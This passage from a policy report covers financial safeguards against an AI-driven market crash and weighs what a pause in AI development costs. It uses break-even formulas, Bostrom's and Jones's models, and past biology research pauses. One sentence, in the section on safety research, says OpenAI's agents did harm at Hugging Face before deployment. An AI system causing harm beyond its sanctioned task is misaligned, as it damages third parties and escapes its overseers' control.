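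**Exposure limits** reduce the size of each loss. International rules normally stop a bank from lending more than 25 per cent of its core capital to a single borrower. In the worked example, if no lender could lend the company more than 3, it would need seven lenders to borrow 20. Each would then lose less than 3, and all would survive. This protection fails if the same lenders have also lent to the company's chip supplier and main customer, because all three loans may go bad together. The IMF therefore wants limits on banks' exposure to the AI sector as a whole.

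Limits on banks can also push lending to private funds, which regulators know less about. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 showed the danger of hidden borrowing. Several banks had financed its bets without knowing how much it had borrowed from the others, and together they lost more than $10 billion. The ECB is considering limits on hedge funds' borrowing and wants funds' withdrawal terms to match how quickly they can sell their assets, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*.

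Ring-fencing is meant to stop a large loss in one part of a bank from spreading to the rest. Since 2019 Britain's biggest banks have had to keep household deposits legally separate from investment banking. No large British bank has failed since then, so the barrier has not faced a real test. The economists Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott found that the rule shifted banks towards mortgages and away from credit lines for companies. Governments can also ring-fence by country, requiring a foreign bank to keep capital in its local branch. But if the United States had completely sealed off ICBC's brokerage, its parent could not have rescued it.

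Diversity of models and suppliers reduces the chance that one flaw affects everyone. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to warn financial firms against relying on a single provider. Diversity costs money, and each extra supplier gives attackers another way in. Products with different names may also run on the same underlying model, so buying several does not guarantee diversity. Chinese models would add real variety for Western banks, but most security officials would probably object.

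### Bringing help and warnings across borders

Some safeguards depend on keeping links between markets open. In a swap line, one central bank lends its currency to another, which lends it to its own banks. During the 2008 crisis, European banks needed dollars that private lenders would no longer supply, and the Federal Reserve had about $580 billion in swaps outstanding at the peak. Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis found that these lines lowered the cost of borrowing dollars abroad, but also that banks with access to them bought more dollar assets, so the lines encouraged some of the exposure they protect against.

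The Federal Reserve has standing swap lines with Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area, but not with China. If an AI crash caused a dollar shortage, Chinese banks would have to rely on China's own large reserves. Swap lines also provide only loans, so they don't cover losses. They could help a sound Japanese bank that was short of dollars for a week, but they could not restore the value of its AI shares.

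Sharing warnings about attacks is a relatively inexpensive way to help other banks protect themselves. In January 2015 thieves stole about $12 million from Ecuador's Banco del Austro by sending false instructions through the SWIFT message system. SWIFT did not learn of the theft at the time. A year later thieves used a similar method to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A warning might not have prevented the second theft, because the central bank's security was poor, but it would have given the bank a reason to check its systems. Banks now share such alerts through industry networks, and the IMF wants better incident reporting.

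A bank that admits an attack may frighten its depositors, and other criminals can learn the method from a detailed alert. Networks can reduce both dangers by leaving out the victim's name and sending the technical details only to members who need them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could carry similar alerts, because an attack like the one on ICBC's brokerage immediately concerns both governments. Milliken and Seers report that the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has also called for countries, especially China, to cooperate on testing new AI models before and after release.

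### Could a pause cause a crash?

A pause in AI development meant to prevent a disaster could cause a financial crisis. AI companies have borrowed on the expectation that better models will bring in more revenue. OpenAI alone has data-centre commitments of more than $750 billion up to 2030, according to *Nvidia-Aktie*. The fall of 4 December followed the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, which the *Wall Street Journal* largely blamed for the company's stalled revenue. A long pause would delay new models at every company, so investors could not just move their money to a rival. In the terms of the worked example, the market can share the small loss from a pause at one company, but a coordinated pause could cause a loss above the turning point.

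The September announcements provide only weak evidence. On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, Nvidia fell 3.15 per cent. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development Rattle* attributes the fall to the essay. Other chip stocks opened lower, but some recovered during the day. One day's trading cannot show what caused the fall, and investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen.

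There appears to be no reliable account of how markets reacted to OpenAI's own pause later that month. However, the S&P 500 reached its record on 6 October, after OpenAI had announced the pause but before it announced the end. A short stop at one company therefore did not prevent the market from rising, but this is little evidence of how the market would react if all the companies stopped for a year.

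The harm from a longer pause would depend on what it covered. If companies stopped training more capable models but kept selling the ones they had, revenue would continue and they would save on research. They could also use some training chips to serve customers. A one-year pause would waste a fifth of a chip's five-year working life only if the chip sat idle. The worst case would be a sudden, open-ended stop after a serious accident, because investors would have no time to adjust and would not know when it would end.

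The case for a pause also depends on the accident it might prevent. Markets lost far more on paper in a single week of November than the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei feared from rogue agents, and no banking crisis followed. But share prices can recover, so a paper loss may matter less than a smaller amount of real damage to hospitals or power grids. The November fall suggests that the financial system could survive a large drop in AI values if companies and funds have not borrowed too much. Limits on borrowing would reduce the financial damage from a later slowdown, even if regulators adopt them for other reasons.

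### Whether high AI values discourage governments from slowing down

Governments have a financial interest in the AI boom. The IMF says AI investment has helped offset the economic drag of the war in the Middle East, and it forecasts global growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026. Many governments already have high debts, so they have less room than in the past to support their economies after a crash. Pension savings and tax revenue also depend on share prices. An official asked to approve a slowdown in AI development would have to accept a visible loss soon in return for a lower risk of an accident that might never happen.

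It is hard to show that this interest has changed any decision. The Trump administration says it refuses a slowdown because of competition with China, a reason that would apply even if AI shares were worth little. Politicians elsewhere have been willing to accept financial losses. Texas and Georgia, which both offer incentives for data centres, elected governors in November who had promised to stop new construction, according to HeadTopics' *S&P 500 falls 10% into correction as AI stock sell-off deepens*. Voters near a data centre notice its noise and its effect on electricity bills, while gains in share prices go mostly to people who live elsewhere.

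A fall in AI share prices could make governments either more or less willing to slow AI development. Once investors have taken their losses, a slowdown would destroy less value. But a government trying to stop a crash may refuse any new rule that could frighten the market. Researchers could look for this reluctance by checking whether officials soften or delay proposed AI rules in the weeks after a large fall in AI shares.

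## What restraint costs beneficial AI work

Lenders and shareholders are not the only people who would lose from a slowdown in AI. Patients might wait longer for new treatments, and hospitals might have to defend their networks with older tools. How much people lose depends on which kind of remedy governments and companies choose:

| Cost | What mainly causes it | Effect of confidence-building measures |
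|---|---|---|
| Later medical and scientific advances | Limits on training and on research methods | Almost none |
| Lost income | Limits on training or release, and investment bans | Some staff and reporting costs |
| Weaker defences | Limits that defenders obey and attackers ignore | Better defences, because warnings spread |
| Less safety research on the newest models | Limits on training and on outsiders' access | More research, through shared tests |
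| Less cross-border science | Investment bans, export controls and secrecy rules | Usually more contact |

Defenders lose most when limits apply to them but not to their attackers. If American companies paused for a year while Chinese developers, who trail them by about seven months, continued at their current pace, criminals could download models as good as the defenders' before the pause ended. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that a more advanced system might have helped reduce.

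Safety researchers also need frontier models to study. Bostrom expects them to make moderate progress before AGI exists, very fast progress in the first weeks or months after they have a working system to examine, and fairly fast progress for about another year. An earlier pause would miss this faster progress, so he recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully. That timing is risky because a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

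Confidence-building measures usually hinder beneficial AI work less than limits do, because they don't require anyone to stop working. ITIF, a Washington think tank, points out that the United States and China can do joint safety research, report incidents and run red-team tests without shared laws. Wasting some government salaries on an unnecessary hotline is a smaller loss than delaying every project covered by an unnecessary pause. Confidence-building measures can still do serious harm if they reveal a company's methods or an unrepaired flaw.

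### A break-even rule

Suppose that launching an advanced AI system now carries a probability p of a disaster that would destroy all its value. Each year of delay forfeits a fraction δ of that value, but waiting T years lowers the risk from p to q. Launching now is worth 1 − p, and launching later is worth (1 − q)(1 − δ)^T. Waiting is better if it cuts the risk, p − q, by more than

(1 − p)/(1 − δ)^T − (1 − p).

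With p at 10 per cent, the required cuts in percentage points are:

| Delay | δ = 1% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 5 years | 4.6 | Impossible |

If each year of delay loses 5 per cent of the value, a two-year delay is worthwhile only if it removes almost all the risk, and a much longer delay can never be worthwhile. If each year loses 1 per cent, even a ten-year delay could be worthwhile. A pause as short as OpenAI's 11 days in September needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile.

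Nobody knows how quickly safety work reduces the risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that starting risk, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 1.0 point when δ is 1 per cent, or 5.4 points when δ is 5 per cent. McAleese's guess implies a cut of about two points over two years, which is enough only in the first case.

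The rule makes waiting look worse than it is. It ignores the value of life during the wait, which people enjoy even if the launch later goes wrong, and the fact that a government can end a delay but cannot undo an extinction.

Other omissions make waiting look better. McAleese points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, so delay leaves them exposed for longer. Natural disasters matter little here, since he uses an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for their total existential risk. Binder (2021) weighs such dangers against safety progress in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In that model, humanity should stop waiting once another year of safety work would improve its chances no more than a year of background danger would reduce them. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could turn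 out to be rational.

The rule also assumes that everyone waits. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the risk may hardly fall. And the rule adds up gains and losses without accounting for who receives them, although a two-year delay could be fatal for a dying patient and make very little difference to a healthy 20-year-old.

### How much value a year of delay forfeits

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much danger society should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however high income rises.

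Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but adopting it carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | AI brings faster growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite income would raise the 4.9 per cent to only 7.1 per cent, because well-being would soon reach its ceiling. Longer lives make a much bigger difference because they offset the risk of death directly. Jones also notes that poorer people gain more from extra income, so they might accept more risk than rich people.

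These figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it, but the same model can also estimate the loss from a delay. With γ at 2, waiting one year loses about 0.2 per cent of the total value if AI brings only growth, and about 0.6 per cent if it also halves the death rate. With γ at 1, the losses are about 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, a two-year delay would therefore have to cut it by between 0.4 and 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

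Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) added this option to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In corrected code from August 2025, a pause is the best choice for some settings.

Bostrom sees greater harm in delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

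A launch that beats never launching may still be worse than a later one. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

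| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. Bostrom finds that people should also wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they value each extra year less as their lives get longer. They have reason to launch sooner if quality of life would be better afterward.

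The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay, however, because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. That rate gives an average of 40 remaining years of life only if the chance of dying never changes with age. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that death rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. Superintelligence would also be unlikely to end most deaths on the day of its launch, since new treatments need trials and factories.

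Spending on safety can also reduce risk, possibly without delaying beneficial AI work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. In most of the cases he considers, it makes sense to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. His baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and no data exist to test this. Some safety work also takes time regardless of how much is spent, such as watching how a system behaves over months of use.

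### Counting future generations

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's calculation leaves such preferences out. In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but set this aside for later work that might never get done.

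Counting future people changes the break-even rule dramatically. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, each year of delay would forfeit roughly a billionth of the total value, so a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about two in a billion. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this reasoning to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* and disputes its use as a reason to delay AI.

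Jones shows that caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious about AI. With γ at 2 and infinite income, giving much more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. Even someone who would accept a 91 per cent risk rather than never have AI has good reason to wait for a safer version, since a one-year delay would forfeit only about 0.5 per cent of the value.

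Governments can act without first settling how much future people count. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think an argument based on the distant future is unsuitable for democratic governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Häggström also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. No institution could organise a worldwide vote on this today. Häggström doubts that many people would accept a large chance of dying soon in return for a chance of living to 1,000. His point shows a weakness in the calculations, which assume that people want whatever maximises their expected years of good life.

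### What two pauses in biology cost

Biologists have paused promising research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes for toxins into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its danger, but that scientists should still hold off on a few experiments.

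The voluntary pause lasted about seven months. It covered types of experiment rather than specific grants, so there appears to be no count of the projects it stopped or of any exceptions. The safety rules that followed hindered research more visibly. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, a British military site, because it needed a high-security laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, but its attempt failed. The start-up Genentech built an insulin gene from chemicals, an approach the rules restricted less, and announced that year that bacteria had produced human insulin. American regulators approved the drug in 1982. The rules made one route to insulin harder but did not delay the drug for long.

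The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer. This research makes a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious to study it. Flu researchers had already observed a year-long moratorium after two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for some experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS. HHS acknowledged in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that such work helps officials to judge which viruses could cause a pandemic and to develop countermeasures.

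The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, according to HHS. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The halted work included attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test vaccines and drugs on the animals. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began (NIH, 2017).

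Nobody can say how many useful discoveries the 11 projects would have made, or whether the pause prevented an accident. The exceptions reduced the loss by letting almost half of the halted projects continue. But a pause in AI training would affect far more people than one covering a few dozen laboratories, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would press much harder for exceptions than university virologists did.

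### Ways to lower the cost, and how people could abuse them

A government could protect research that poses little danger by pausing only the largest training runs of general-purpose models and leaving smaller scientific models alone. But developers could then design projects to fall just outside the definition. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a similar dispute in virus research. NIH managers flagged proposed experiments with bat coronaviruses and MERS during the 2014–17 pause, but they and the reviewers decided that the pause did not cover the experiments. The organisation campaigns against risky virus research, and the reviewers may have applied the definition in good faith.

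A written definition also gives researchers little protection if officials can stretch it to stop every project that might meet it. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH staff drew up a list of projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's leaders ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

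Exemptions for medical and safety work would preserve some of the most valuable uses of AI. The MIRI draft treaty, which accepts a severe loss of new AI research, would allow exceptions for large specialised models such as medical ones. A company could abuse this by training a general-purpose model on medical records and other data and calling it a medical project. Even a genuine medical model can be dangerous, because knowledge that helps to design a drug can also help to design a poison. A developer could similarly abuse a safety exemption by training a more capable model and claiming to need it for safety research.

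The 2014 pause let the head of the agency funding a project grant an exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. An agency that wants its own projects to succeed is a poor judge of such requests. An independent panel could decide on AI exemptions instead, publish how many it grants and for what purpose, and limit each model's compute and later uses. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Civilian researchers could then lose their work while the most dangerous projects continued.

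A fixed end date prevents a pause from continuing just because nobody acts to end it. The 2014 pause had no such date. The 2025 suspension will last at least until a new policy takes effect, according to NIH, so any government delay in issuing the policy will prolong it. If a pause instead ends automatically unless officials renew it, those who want it to continue have to get it renewed. Officials could still renew it every time, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to get in later.

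If a pause has an end date, developers could prepare enormous training runs for that day, as could states under a treaty. Progress could then be more sudden than if they had never paused. Regulators could reduce this danger by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, each dependent on the results of safety tests.

Letting people keep using existing models probably does the most to reduce the loss of benefits. If a complete halt would forfeit 5 per cent of AI's value each year and continued use preserves four fifths of that, the annual loss falls to 1 per cent. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, a two-year delay would then have to lower it by 1.8 percentage points to be justified, rather than 9.7. Doctors could keep using their diagnostic tools, and companies would still earn money to pay for safety research.

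But this design has the same loophole as the MIRI treaty, because developers could use existing models to help design better ones and present the work as ordinary use. Regulators could cap the compute each developer uses for its own AI research and require the developer to keep records for auditors. Hospitals and other outside customers would not need such a cap, so most beneficial uses could continue without anyone monitoring what people ask the models to do.
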